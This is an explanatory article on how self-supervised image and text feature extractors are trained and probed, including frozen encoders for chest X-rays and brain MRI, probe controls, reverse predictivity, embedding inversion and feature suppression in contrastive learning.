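# What general-purpose feature extractors encode, and what the classifiers built on them rely on

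## Feature extractors trained without labels, and the classifiers built on them

A feature extractor, or encoder, is a model that turns an input, such as a photograph, a recording, a passage of text or a row of a table, into a fixed-length list of numbers called a representation or an embedding. Engineers usually train the extractor on a very large dataset without specifying the eventual task. They then train a small classifier, called the head, to turn the representation into a decision, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether to approve a loan.

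The recipe has spread largely because raw data is plentiful and expert labels are scarce. A hospital may hold millions of X-rays, only a few thousand of which a radiologist has labeled for a given disease. But the recipe also makes the finished classifier hard to inspect. The head works on numbers that nobody chose or named, so finding out why the system flagged a particular patient means examining both the extractor and the head.

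The extractor is a function f that maps an input x to a representation h = f(x). The head is a function g that maps h to a decision, so the whole system computes g(f(x)). An input feature is one raw coordinate of x, such as a pixel, a word or a table column. A characteristic is something about the input that a person can name, such as the patient's sex, the type of tumour or the make of the scanner. In a table, a characteristic is often also an input feature, since age, for example, may be a column. In an X-ray, no single pixel holds the patient's age, though the whole image gives a fair idea of it.

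### One chest X-ray, from pixels to a score

RAD-DINO is a feature extractor for chest X-rays. Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues made it by continuing to train a general-purpose image model on 838,000 X-rays, without text or diagnoses (*Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*, 2024).

An X-ray enters the network as a grid of 518 by 518 pixels, about 268,000 brightness values. The network cuts the grid into 1,369 square patches, each 14 pixels on a side, and turns every patch into a vector. Twelve layers then update each patch's vector using the vectors of the others. One extra vector, which belongs to no patch, passes through the same layers and collects information from the whole image. The 768 numbers it holds after the last layer are h.

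The head can be tiny by comparison. Logistic regression, a common choice, multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈ + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Training the head means finding 769 values, the weights and the constant. The extractor has about 87 million, and none of them change.

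Heads this simple work reasonably well. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic regressions to the vectors of five extractors, including RAD-DINO. The vectors contained from 512 to 4,096 numbers. They measured each head by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The RAD-DINO head for an enlarged heart reached 0.900 on one public dataset. Across all five extractors, three conditions and three datasets, AUCs ranged from 0.642 to 0.913, and lung lesions were generally the hardest condition to detect.

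### Four ways to train the extractor

When there are no task labels, engineers create a training target from the data. Four methods account for most of the image extractors in this field.

The most literal method is to hide part of the input and train the network to fill it in. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), He, Chen and colleagues hid about 75 per cent of an image's patches, passed only the visible ones through the encoder, and trained a second, smaller network (the decoder) to reconstruct the missing pixels. After training, they discarded the decoder and kept the encoder. The language model BERT was trained by applying the same idea to words, but typically with only 15 per cent of the text hidden. Images need heavier masking because neighbouring patches are so similar that a network can fill a small gap by extending lines and textures. Some newer variants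 predict the representation of the hidden part instead of its pixels, as *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes.

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced a second method, SimCLR, which makes two altered copies of each image by cropping, recolouring and blurring it at random. Training then pulls the two copies' vectors together and pushes them away from the vectors of all the other images in the batch. With a batch of 4,096 images, each copy has one correct partner among 8,191 candidates. During training, SimCLR also places a "projection head" on top of the extractor, which is separate from the head that makes decisions and is discarded afterwards.

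Self-distillation, the method behind DINO, trains a network without comparing each image with other images. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) used two networks of identical design, a "student" and a "teacher". The teacher receives only large crops of an image, while the student receives both large and small crops. Training adjusts the student until its output on one crop matches the teacher's output on another. The teacher isn't trained directly, and its weights are a slowly updated moving average of the student's. The two networks could match by producing the same output for every image, which would make that output useless. Caron and colleagues prevented this with two small corrections to the teacher's output. One stops any single coordinate from dominating, and the other stops the output from becoming uniform across coordinates.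 RAD-DINO uses a successor of this method, DINOv2, which adds a masking task on patches.

The last method, CLIP, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each batch of N pairs has N² possible pairings of an image with a text, of which N are real. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the rest.

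Whether CLIP is trained without labels depends on what counts as a label. Radford and colleagues note that the inventors of four similar methods had called them unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised, respectively. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) classes captions as weak supervision, which seems right, because a caption is written by a person and steers the representation towards whatever people choose to write down about pictures. It is still not a task label, since nobody wrote it to record whether a patient has pneumonia. The difference can be small, though. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (Ilse, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes MedImageInsight, a CLIP-style extractor whose training feeds the names of disease categories to the text encoder as if they were captions, so its training already includes some of the tasks it may later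 be used for.

Each of these objectives leaves its own mark on what the vector contains, which is a large subject in itself.

### Why the axes of a representation have no given meaning

The outputs of a disease classifier have meanings that somebody defined. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of an idealised prostate cancer model with two outputs, the probability of death with treatment and the probability of death without it. Both outputs mean something to a doctor, and the difference between them is the effect of the treatment. The 768 axes of a representation have no predefined meanings, which is a problem because most explanation methods require the user to choose an output to explain.

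The axes of the representation space can be arbitrary. Suppose the same rotation R of the 768-dimensional space is applied to every representation and to the head's weights. The new score depends on (Rw)·(Rh), which equals w·h because rotations preserve lengths and angles. Every patient gets the same score as before, but every coordinate is now a mixture of the old ones. For extractors trained in the manner of CLIP, *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) proves that rotating the image encoder and the text encoder together also leaves all the similarities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. On this result the single coordinates "carry no intrinsic meaning", and only quantities that a rotation preserves are meaningful, such as the angle between two patients' vectors. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions on the data,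 two image-text models trained independently end up with representations that differ by such a rotation. If so, finding that coordinate 412 is interesting in one model is no reason to look at coordinate 412 in the other.

A coordinate may still have a meaning. The proof covers vectors that training compares by angle, not the hidden layers of an ordinary network. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports an experiment on a small image classifier that was 92 per cent accurate. The experimenters rotated a hidden layer at random and retrained the layers after it, which in principle could have undone the rotation. Accuracy fell significantly and retraining did not restore it, so the individual neurons in that network did matter. The definition of h gives its axes no meaning, but whether an axis has acquired one during training has to be tested.

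### One extractor, many heads

Since h was not made for one task, people can use it for several. Ilse and colleagues used chest X-ray extractors to detect abnormalities, to find and outline tubes and lines in the chest, and to draft reports. *Big, Bright, or Invisible* (2026), a benchmark of extractors for chest CT scans, classifies the same vectors with logistic regression and with two methods that don't use a trained head. One is a vote among the five most similar stored scans. The other, possible where the extractor has a matching text encoder, compares the scan with a sentence saying that a finding is present and another saying that it is absent.

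In all these cases the builders usually freeze the extractor, meaning that they leave its weights unchanged while they train the heads. One reason is to save computation. Siméoni and colleagues point out that a single pass through a frozen network can serve many tasks at once, and Caron and colleagues computed the vectors for a whole training set once and stored them for reuse. Another reason is that labels can be scarce. Pérez-García and colleagues trained linear heads for several chest conditions on 1,500 labelled images, which is a small number for retraining 87 million weights. Freezing also lets builders add a head for tuberculosis without affecting the existing head for pneumonia.

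Freezing the extractor reduces accuracy. With the masked autoencoder of He and colleagues, a linear head on a frozen extractor correctly classified 73.5 per cent of images on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy rose to 84.9 per cent when training also adjusted the extractor. A head on a frozen extractor also cannot use any information that the extractor has left out of its output, h.

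### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask what a classifier "uses" are usually asking whether a characteristic is present in the representation, whether it can be read out, whether the classifier's head relies on it, or whether a person can follow the resulting decision.

Suppose a letting agent interviews applicants for a flat and writes a card about each one, and the landlord picks a tenant from the cards without meeting anyone. The agent is like the feature extractor, and the landlord is like the classifier built on it. The card doesn't give the applicant's age, but it gives the year they left school, from which the landlord could estimate it.

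Suppose a landlord chooses between applicants using a card of facts about each one. The card gives the year the applicant left school, which fixes their age to within a few years. A reader can work out the age by subtraction, but not by scanning the card for the word "age". The landlord may look at income and ignore the school year. Giving the landlord two cards that differ only in that year would show whether it changes the answer. The landlord might also score forty entries on the card, multiply each score by a private weight and add up the results. A rejected applicant who obtained every entry and weight could still have trouble saying, in terms they could dispute, why someone else got the flat.

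The same gaps appear with X-rays. Presence and readability are the hardest pair to separate, because the only way to show that something is present is to read it out, usually with a probe, a small model trained for the purpose. Muthyala and colleagues pasted tiny blurred squares into X-rays and trained logistic regressions to tell the altered images from the clean ones. Working from the single image vector, these scored between 0.500 and 0.503 for all five extractors on all three datasets, no better than chance. The blur was detectable in the pixels, at least on one dataset, where a network that looked directly at the right spot detected the larger squares with an AUC of 0.983. Muthyala and colleagues conclude that the image vector had lost the signal. The result rules out only probes as simple as logistic regression, and a more flexible model might have found a trace. Their tests on real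 lesions strengthen the case. Probes that read only the patch vectors lying over a marked lesion scored at least 0.899 for every extractor and lesion type. What a probe can recover therefore depends on which of the extractor's vectors it receives, though in this experiment someone had to supply the location of the lesion first.

A classifier head can use a characteristic only if the representation encodes it, but the fact that it is encoded does not show that the head uses it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about networks trained on disease labels, and it applies equally to extractors trained without labels. For example, Pérez-García and colleagues predicted patients' sex from RAD-DINO's vectors with 99.6 per cent accuracy using only a linear classifier. This shows that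 the vectors encode sex and that a linear classifier can read it, but not whether a pneumonia head on the same vectors would change its score if only the patient's sex were different.

A logistic regression on h is about as simple as a classifier gets, and a person can confirm its score by hand by adding up 768 products. But each product is a numbered coordinate times its weight, and none of these products can be read as a fact about the heart or lungs. If the inputs were a handful of named table columns, such as income and missed payments, a loan officer could discuss the same arithmetic with the applicant.

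## What can be read out of a representation

A vector of 768 unnamed numbers can encode many familiar characteristics, such as a patient's age or the scanner that took the picture. Before looking for one, a researcher has to decide what counts as finding it. Two definitions are in use, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same vector.

### Presence and decodability

A characteristic c is present in a representation h if knowing h reduces the uncertainty about c. Mutual information measures the reduction:

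I(c; h) = H(c) − H(c | h)

H(c) is the entropy of c, which measures in bits how uncertain its value is, and H(c | h) is the entropy that remains once h is known. Suppose c is which of two scanners took an image, and the hospital uses them equally often. Then H(c) is 1 bit. If h determines which scanner took the image, H(c | h) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit.

This definition puts no limit on how hard the reader has to work. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. Their mutual information with the opponent's plans is high, because unlimited computing power would break the code, but someone with an ordinary computer can learn almost nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family V of permitted predictors and ask how much those predictors gain from h:

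I_V(h → c) = H_V(c) − H_V(c | h)

Here H_V(c | h) is the lowest average log loss that any member of V achieves when it receives h, and H_V(c) is the lowest that any member achieves without h. Log loss is a penalty that grows as the predictor gives less probability to the right answer. A characteristic c is decodable by V when H_V(c) − H_V(c | h) is above zero. If V contains every possible function, this difference is the ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions, it is the variance in c that the regression explains, which equals R² times the total variance in c.

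Suppose h has two coordinates, each +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The picture comes from scanner A when the signs agree and from scanner B when they differ. The vector determines the scanner, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the best logistic regression gives both coordinates a weight of zero and every picture a 50 per cent chance of coming from A, because no weighted sum of the coordinates can separate matching signs from differing ones. For that family of probes, the decodable information is 0 bits. If we add a third coordinate, the product of the other two, it is +1 for scanner A and −1 for scanner B. A logistic regression can then predict the scanner perfectly, although the first two coordinates already determined the third.

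Computation can thus raise decodability, but it can never raise mutual information. The same thing happens inside a real extractor. Lei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Super-Resolution in the Right Latent Space*, took each of the 24 layers of DINOv3-L, a successor of the DINO models, and trained a small decoder to rebuild the picture from it. They also trained a linear probe on each layer to name the object in the picture. From the first layer to the last, the quality of the rebuilt picture fell from 40.95 to 28.09 decibels, which means that the squared error grew about nineteenfold. The probe's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 6.5 to 83.6 per cent. (Each decoder was fitted to only a few images, so the decibel figures may not hold for others.)

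It takes little for information to be present in a representation. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that if BERT gives every sentence its own distinct vectors, those vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same holds for pictures if no two share a vector. An X-ray of 518 by 518 pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, takes up about 87 times as many bits as 768 numbers of 32 bits each, so h cannot give every possible picture its own vector, but it has more than enough values for all the X-rays that anyone will ever take. The tiny blurred squares that Muthyala and colleagues could not detect with logistic regression may well be present in this sense, since a minute difference between two vectors would be enough.

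Mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors. In practice, researchers measure decodability instead, and a probe's log loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

### How to run a probe

Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, used a typical procedure to probe feature extractors for brain MRI. The procedure starts with inputs for which the characteristic being probed is already known. Rahbar used scans of 546 people from six research centres, along with each person's centre, age, sex and autism diagnosis.

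The frozen extractor turns every scan into a vector. The researcher must choose which layer to read and how to combine the values from different parts of the image. Rahbar read the network at five depths and averaged over space at each, giving one vector per person at each depth. After putting all coordinates on a common scale, Rahbar trained a logistic regression on 70 per cent of the people to predict the centre and tested it on the other 30 per cent.

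The raw accuracy needs adjusting, because guessing among six centres is harder than guessing between two sexes. For K categories, Rahbar used

d = (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

with negative values set to zero. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each category. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. For age, which is a number, Rahbar fitted a linear regression and reported R².

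The analysis has to be repeated on different splits of the people, because a single split can give misleading results. Rahbar used 50 random splits for the main results. On a single split, pretraining seemed to improve the prediction of sex, age or diagnosis by at least 0.05 in five of 30 comparisons. Averaged over the 50 splits, it did so in only one, and the intervals for that comparison overlapped. Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network mattered less. The network predicted the centre no better, so that information was already linearly readable.

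### From a successful probe to a learned characteristic

A common next step is to conclude that the extractor has learned the characteristic. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A probe on h predicts the characteristic for new inputs, well above chance.
2. The probe reads the characteristic from h, and does not work it out for itself from other material in h.
3. The characteristic is readable because of the extractor's training. An untrained network of the same design, or the raw input, would not have done as well.
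4. The characteristic accounts for a substantial part of how representations differ from one another.
5. So the extractor has learned the characteristic, in the sense that it organises its representations around it.

A probe's score supports only the first premise. Each of the others has a rival explanation that has proved correct in at least some cases. The premise about substantial variation is unnecessary if "learned" means only that training made the characteristic easier to read out, but many claims about what models have learned need the stronger meaning.

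### Did the probe do the learning?

The worry that probes learn too much themselves became pressing in research on language models. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes on ELMo, a model that gives a vector for each word in a sentence. The probes could predict a word's part of speech from its vector with about 97 per cent accuracy. To find out how much of this accuracy could come from memorising, Hewitt and Liang invented a task with no linguistic content. They gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising the word and remembering its tag.

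A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on parts of speech and 92.8 per cent on the random tags. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity. By this measure the linear probe was far better, at 26.0 points against 4.5. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second was more selective.

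Pimentel and colleagues rejected the distinction between a probe that learns the task from h and an h that encodes the answer, because a probe cannot extract information that isn't there. They recommend using the most accurate probe available, even if it is complex, because it gives the tightest lower bound. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more technical objection, that random labels may not isolate the probe's own contribution as cleanly as Hewitt and Liang assumed. Its probe, which used a prompt to get answers from the language model, reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on random tags, even though other tests in the paper suggested it was the least likely to learn the task itself.

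The dispute is largely about which question to ask. Pimentel and colleagues are right about whether information is present in a representation. For the classifiers described here, though, the useful question is usually what a simple head could pick up, so the probe should be about as simple as the head. The random-tag control does not carry over directly to X-rays. It works because the same words appear in training and testing, so a probe can memorise their tags, whereas no method can guess a new patient's random label. Memorisation becomes a danger again if scans of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets.

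### Untrained networks and shrunken scans

Even a simple probe cannot show where the readable information came from. Rahbar's study, published in August 2026, compared three copies of one network design, SwinUNETR. One was pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, another was pretrained on CT scans, and the third was untrained, with random weights. Rahbar also shrank each scan to a cube of 12 by 12 by 12 values and gave these directly to the probe. The scores below are for predicting the centre from the network's deepest layer or from the shrunken scan, using people from two separate collections of scans.

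| What the probe received | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-pretrained network | 0.948 | 0.87 |
| CT-pretrained network | 0.926 | 0.79 |
| Untrained network | 0.956 | 0.88 |
| Shrunken scan, no network | 0.95 | not reported |

The last two rows show that the study's finding is about MRI scans rather than what brain models learn. Centres differ in their scanners and settings, and these differences are coarse enough to survive drastic shrinking. Random layers mix the values of a scan, but scans that differ at the input still tend to differ at the output.

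The centre label also reflects whom each centre recruited. When Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the vectors, the deep layers kept at least 95 per cent of their score. Unrecorded differences, such as how much people moved in the scanner, could still affect the score.

A network's design can also favour one characteristic of its input over another before any training. In a companion test on functional MRI, which tracks brain activity over time, a probe could predict both centre (0.81) and age (R² of 0.507) from the raw measurements. After five random layers, the score for centre was still 0.36, but the score for age was essentially zero. Rahbar therefore recommends reporting both controls, the untrained network and the raw input.

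The study leaves open whether pretraining helps networks predict sex, age or diagnosis, which is what clinicians would most want to know. It found no reliable advantage, but all the networks predicted these poorly, with a best score of 0.41 in the first collection. Rahbar acknowledges that the comparison might have missed a real advantage. The comparison also covered only two pretrained models, both of the same design.

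Training did improve probe results in *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026), which used data from particle detectors. Untrained networks with random weights already did much better than a naive classifier, and the further gains from training were larger for one network design than for the other.

### Readable but minor

Even when a trained extractor clearly beats its untrained counterpart, the characteristic may still be a small detail that a linear probe happens to pick out. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) argues that we should expect a probe to find such details in any sufficiently rich vector.

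The argument starts from an older result about random features. Each output of a random network is some arbitrary function of the input, and a linear probe adds these functions together with learned weights. With enough different functions, it can build almost any smooth function, much as adding enough pure tones of different pitch can build almost any sound. Formally, suppose the target belongs to a class of smooth functions that depends on how the features are drawn. Then for any error ε, there is a number of random features beyond which, with high probability, some linear readout recovers the target with a mean squared error of at most ε. In a simulation with points on a plane, a linear probe could recover each point's position almost perfectly from only about 100 outputs of a random network.

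A high score is therefore compatible with two very different representations. In one, the characteristic is among the main ways in which vectors differ. In the other, it is one of countless things that a weighted sum could extract. To tell them apart, Kutluozen and colleagues turn the regression round. They predict the whole vector h from the list of characteristics z, and compute the share of the variance in h that the prediction explains:

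R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − (Wz + μ)‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

where W and μ are the best-fitting weights and constants. They call this reverse predictivity.

Suppose a vector has ten uncorrelated coordinates. One is the patient's age, rescaled to have a variance of 1, and each of the other nine has a variance of 11 and is unrelated to age. A probe can recover age perfectly, so the forward R² is 1. But the total variance is 100, so age explains 1 per cent of it. No single characteristic could linearly explain more than 11 per cent, the share along the vector's axis of greatest variance, so age explains an eleventh of the attainable maximum. For k independent characteristics, the maximum is the share of variance along the k axes of greatest variance, known as the leading principal components.

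Kutluozen and colleagues applied this to DINOv3-B/16, whose vectors have 768 coordinates, using a set of computer-drawn scenes called SVG-World. Each scene contains four people and two animals, whose positions give twelve known quantities. A linear probe recovered the positions from the vectors with an average R² of 0.88. Predicting the vectors from the positions gave an R² of 0.18, compared with 0.02 for an untrained copy of the extractor. In one of the two drawing styles, this second R² was 0.212 and the highest attainable was 0.609, so the trained extractor reached about 35% of what was attainable. The untrained copy reached 5%.

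So training had a substantial effect. It also improved the forward score, which was 0.33 for the untrained copy, or 0.66 when the experimenters tuned the probe's regularisation. But even in these bare scenes, most of the variation among DINOv3 vectors is not a linear function of the figures' positions. From the smallest to the largest of the three DINOv3 models, the positions became easier to read (forward R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914) but accounted for a smaller share of the variance (reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169).

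That is hardly a defect in an extractor meant for many tasks. Kutluozen and colleagues say nobody should expect such an extractor to be organised around any particular list of characteristics. In their simulation, a network trained to output positions came close to a reverse R² of 1 only when training penalised large weights. Without the penalty, the positions were just as readable, but the reverse R² was 0.78.

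The measure has limits of its own, which they set out in some detail:

- It depends on which characteristics are on the list and how they are coded. On two standard sets of test images, the trained extractor was easier to read than its untrained copy but had the lower reverse R². In two of six comparisons on such sets, the winner changed with the coding.
- It is linear, so a characteristic that the vector follows faithfully along a curve gets a low score.
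- It goes by variance, so it undercounts characteristics that are rare or that move the vector only slightly. A head can put a large weight on a direction with little variance, and a low score is no evidence that it doesn't.

A probe can also fail on a representation that is perfectly linear in its characteristics. This happens under superposition, when a vector holds more characteristics than it has dimensions. For example, a two-dimensional vector can hold three characteristics of varying strength, each pushing it along one of three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart. If only one is active at a time, the vector's direction shows which one, and its length shows how strongly. No linear readout can recover this, because the three arrows add up to zero, so any linear readout that gives zero for two of them must also give zero for the third. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy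 is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a representation is linear. *Excess Separability* (2026) likewise treats a failed linear probe as only weak evidence that a property is absent.

### Predicting the representation from its characteristics

Reverse predictivity treats a list of characteristics together, while an encoding probe uses the same kind of regression to separate them. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) developed the probe for speech and text models in *Beyond Decodability*, borrowing an approach that neuroscientists use on brain recordings.

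Their motivating case is wav2vec2, a feature extractor for speech. Ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound being uttered with 70.3 per cent, each at its best layer. The two tasks differ in difficulty and number of categories, and nothing puts their scores on a common scale, so the gap doesn't show that the representation is more about voices than about sounds.

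Shen and colleagues instead predicted wav2vec2's vectors from everything they could measure about the recording: acoustic properties such as pitch, the speech sounds, the speaker, the grammar and the words. They then refitted the regression without each group in turn and recorded how much more of the variance went unexplained. Leaving out the speaker increased the unexplained variance less than leaving out either the acoustics or the speech sounds, the opposite of what the accuracies had seemed to show. In a version of the model fine-tuned to recognise speakers, speech sounds could still be decoded from the top layers but contributed almost nothing to the variance there.

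Many words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for grammar may only be recognising words. The regression method also addresses this problem, which random tags and untrained networks do not. Including both word identity and grammatical category in the regression shows whether grammar adds anything once the words are known. Grammar did add something in both BERT and the speech models, though less than the words did.

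The method can detect only the characteristics that someone has listed. If one is left out, the variance it explains may be attributed to a correlated characteristic on the list. A group described by many numbers also has more chances to explain variance than a group described by few, so Shen and colleagues advise caution in ranking them. Like an ordinary probe, the method cannot show which characteristics a classifier relies on.

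### Rebuilding the input

Inversion is an attempt to reconstruct the original input from its representation. A person can then look at the result to see what survived, without needing a list of characteristics.

One way to reconstruct a picture from its features is to start with an arbitrary picture and adjust its pixels until the extractor's output matches those features. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) did this with DINOv2 and CLIP, without using a separate model of what pictures look like. They recovered recognisable originals from the early layers of CLIP and the early to middle layers of DINOv2 even after adding heavy noise to the features, which shows that many different vectors can be turned back into the same picture.

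The other way is to train a decoder on pairs of inputs and representations. When such a decoder does badly, either it is too weak or the representation lacks the detail. *DINO-Tok* (2025) reports a test of these two explanations using the high-level features of a DINO model. More than doubling the size of the decoder improved the reconstruction only from 19.44 to 19.56 decibels, whereas adding features from other layers raised it to 25.07 with the smaller decoder. Most of the missing detail was therefore absent from the high-level features. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports much better reconstructions from adding several layers together than from using the last one alone.

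Text inversion has become a privacy concern because companies often store vectors on the assumption that they hide the original words. In a method called vec2text, one language model guesses the text from its vector. The attacker runs that guess through the same extractor and compares the two vectors, and a second language model uses the difference to write a better guess. In 2023 its inventors recovered 92 per cent of short texts exactly in their best setting. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried the method on newer commercial extractors with at most five rounds of correction. From OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related instructions and 24.5 per cent of general ones word for word. The texts were only 60 to 80 characters long. The health-related ones were prompts on medical topics, often with stock phrasing, so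 the 47.4 per cent figure can't be applied to patients' notes.

A good reconstruction may partly reflect the decoder's own knowledge, since a model trained on millions of examples can fill gaps with whatever is typical. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by training a language model to answer questions about a picture from the picture's vector alone. The model scored 32.92 out of 100 with vectors from one extractor, 20.25 when the vector was replaced with zeros, and 21.13 when it was replaced with the vector of a different picture. The vectors' contribution was uneven. The best scores were 62.67 on questions about everyday scenes, 23.67 on text within photographs and 15.19 on documents such as forms and charts, while a model that could see the pictures scored above 80 on all three.

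## What the training objective keeps, discards and amplifies

Training adjusts an extractor's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the extractor does its training task. A characteristic can enter the vector because it helps with that task or correlates with something that helps. It can also survive because nothing removed it. Differences between scanners survived this way even in Rahbar's untrained network.

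A masked autoencoder's loss is the error in the pixels it reconstructs. Lighting, colour and texture all help to predict those pixels, and a characteristic affects the loss roughly in proportion to how many pixels it changes and by how much, so a shadow across half the picture matters far more than a spot five pixels wide. CLIP's loss depends on matching pictures with captions, so a characteristic helps if it distinguishes a picture's caption from the others in the batch. In contrastive learning on images alone, engineers largely determine which characteristics matter by choosing how to alter the images.

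### What happens to colour

Let x be one altered copy, or view, of an image. SimCLR's loss for it is

loss = −log [ exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(s(x, xᵢ)/τ) ]

Here x⁺ is the other view of the same image, s is the cosine similarity of two vectors, and the sum runs over all candidates in the batch, including x⁺. The temperature τ is a constant, and a small value gives more weight to the wrong candidates most similar to x. The loss falls when the two views get more similar vectors and when different images get less similar ones.

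Suppose the vector has two parts, a·u for shape and b·v for colour, where u and v are vectors of length 1 and a² + b² = 1. Two views of a car have the same u, so their similarity is a² + b²(v·v′), where v′ is the second view's v. If random recolouring makes v·v′ zero on average, the average similarity is a², which is highest when b is 0 and falls as more weight goes to colour.

Without recolouring, v and v′ are the same and their similarity is 1 for every choice of a and b, so only the comparison with other images matters. If every photograph has its own mix of colours, colour alone may be enough to tell them apart, in which case shape adds little.

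### A theorem about content and style

A theorem by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, makes the first half of this reasoning precise. They suppose that some function f produces each image from two groups of hidden variables, x = f(c, s). An alteration always leaves the content c unchanged and may change the style s. The theorem needs three conditions:

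- The function f is smooth, and c and s can be recovered exactly from the image by a function that is also smooth.
- The variables are continuous, and practically every combination of their values can occur.
- Each style variable has some chance of changing, and the changes cover a whole neighbourhood of the old values.

Now take an extractor g whose output has exactly as many numbers as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1. Suppose it minimises

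E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x̃ is the altered image and H is an entropy that grows as the outputs spread out. Then g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. The output contains all of the content, and it depends on style only through content.

The proof first shows that some extractor reaches the minimum by ignoring style and spreading its outputs evenly. Any other extractor that reaches the minimum must also spread its outputs evenly and give both views the same output. That output can't depend on style anywhere, because the small style changes guaranteed by the third condition would then sometimes give the two views different outputs. The even spread ensures that different contents get different outputs. SimCLR's loss approaches this objective as the number of comparison images grows, so the theorem helps explain why SimCLR works.

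Style can remain predictable from the features even after training discards it. In a simulation with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues recovered the content almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.98). The R² for style was at most 0.07 when all the variables were independent and 0.37 when the variables within each group were correlated. It reached 0.80 when content also partly caused style, because content then predicts much of the style.

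They also trained extractors on computer-drawn scenes containing one of seven objects. An object's class is the same in both views, so by the theorem the extractor should keep it. When small crops were the only alteration, a linear probe named the object correctly 14 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The background hue, which cropping doesn't change, could be recovered perfectly. When they added recolouring, accuracy on the object rose to 100 per cent and the R² for background hue fell to 0.02.

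Several assumptions fail here. Object class is discrete, not continuous. Recolouring produces pictures that f cannot generate, because the scenes vary only in hue and recolouring changes more than hue. Real alterations also tend to change several variables together, so they don't cover a whole neighbourhood. Training uses finite data and may not reach the true minimum.

The length of the output is another problem, because nobody knows how many content variables a photograph has. In the simulations, an output that was too short encoded only a mixture of the content variables. One that was longer than the content needed also encoded style, because that increased the entropy. A vector of 768 numbers may well be longer than the content of a photograph needs.

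Even where the theorem holds, "content" means only whatever the alterations leave unchanged. An engineer who randomly varies the brightness of X-rays treats brightness as style, even if a later diagnosis depends on it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues single out medical imaging as a field where the choice of alterations needs care.

### When an easy characteristic crowds out a harder one

The extractor that learned the background and missed the object is an example of feature suppression. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, studied this under controlled conditions. In one experiment, they placed two handwritten digits on a 112-by-112-pixel canvas, keeping one 20 pixels wide and enlarging the other from 20 to 80. As the larger digit grew, a linear probe's accuracy on the smaller one fell from 98.7 to 20.3 per cent, close to the 16.5 per cent for an untrained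 network. Accuracy on the larger digit stayed around 99 per cent. A network trained on the digits' labels still recognised the smaller digit 99.0 per cent of the time, so the network could learn both.

In another experiment, Chen, Luo and Li attached a random number to each image as extra channels that the alterations did not change. A few bits were enough to stop SimCLR from learning anything useful about the picture. Twenty bits give about a million possible numbers, so in a batch of 4,096 images a given image shares its number with another only 0.4 per cent of the time, and matching the numbers almost solves the training task. The extra bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input. In preliminary tests, they also suppressed learning about the picture in BYOL, a method that matches two views without comparing different images.

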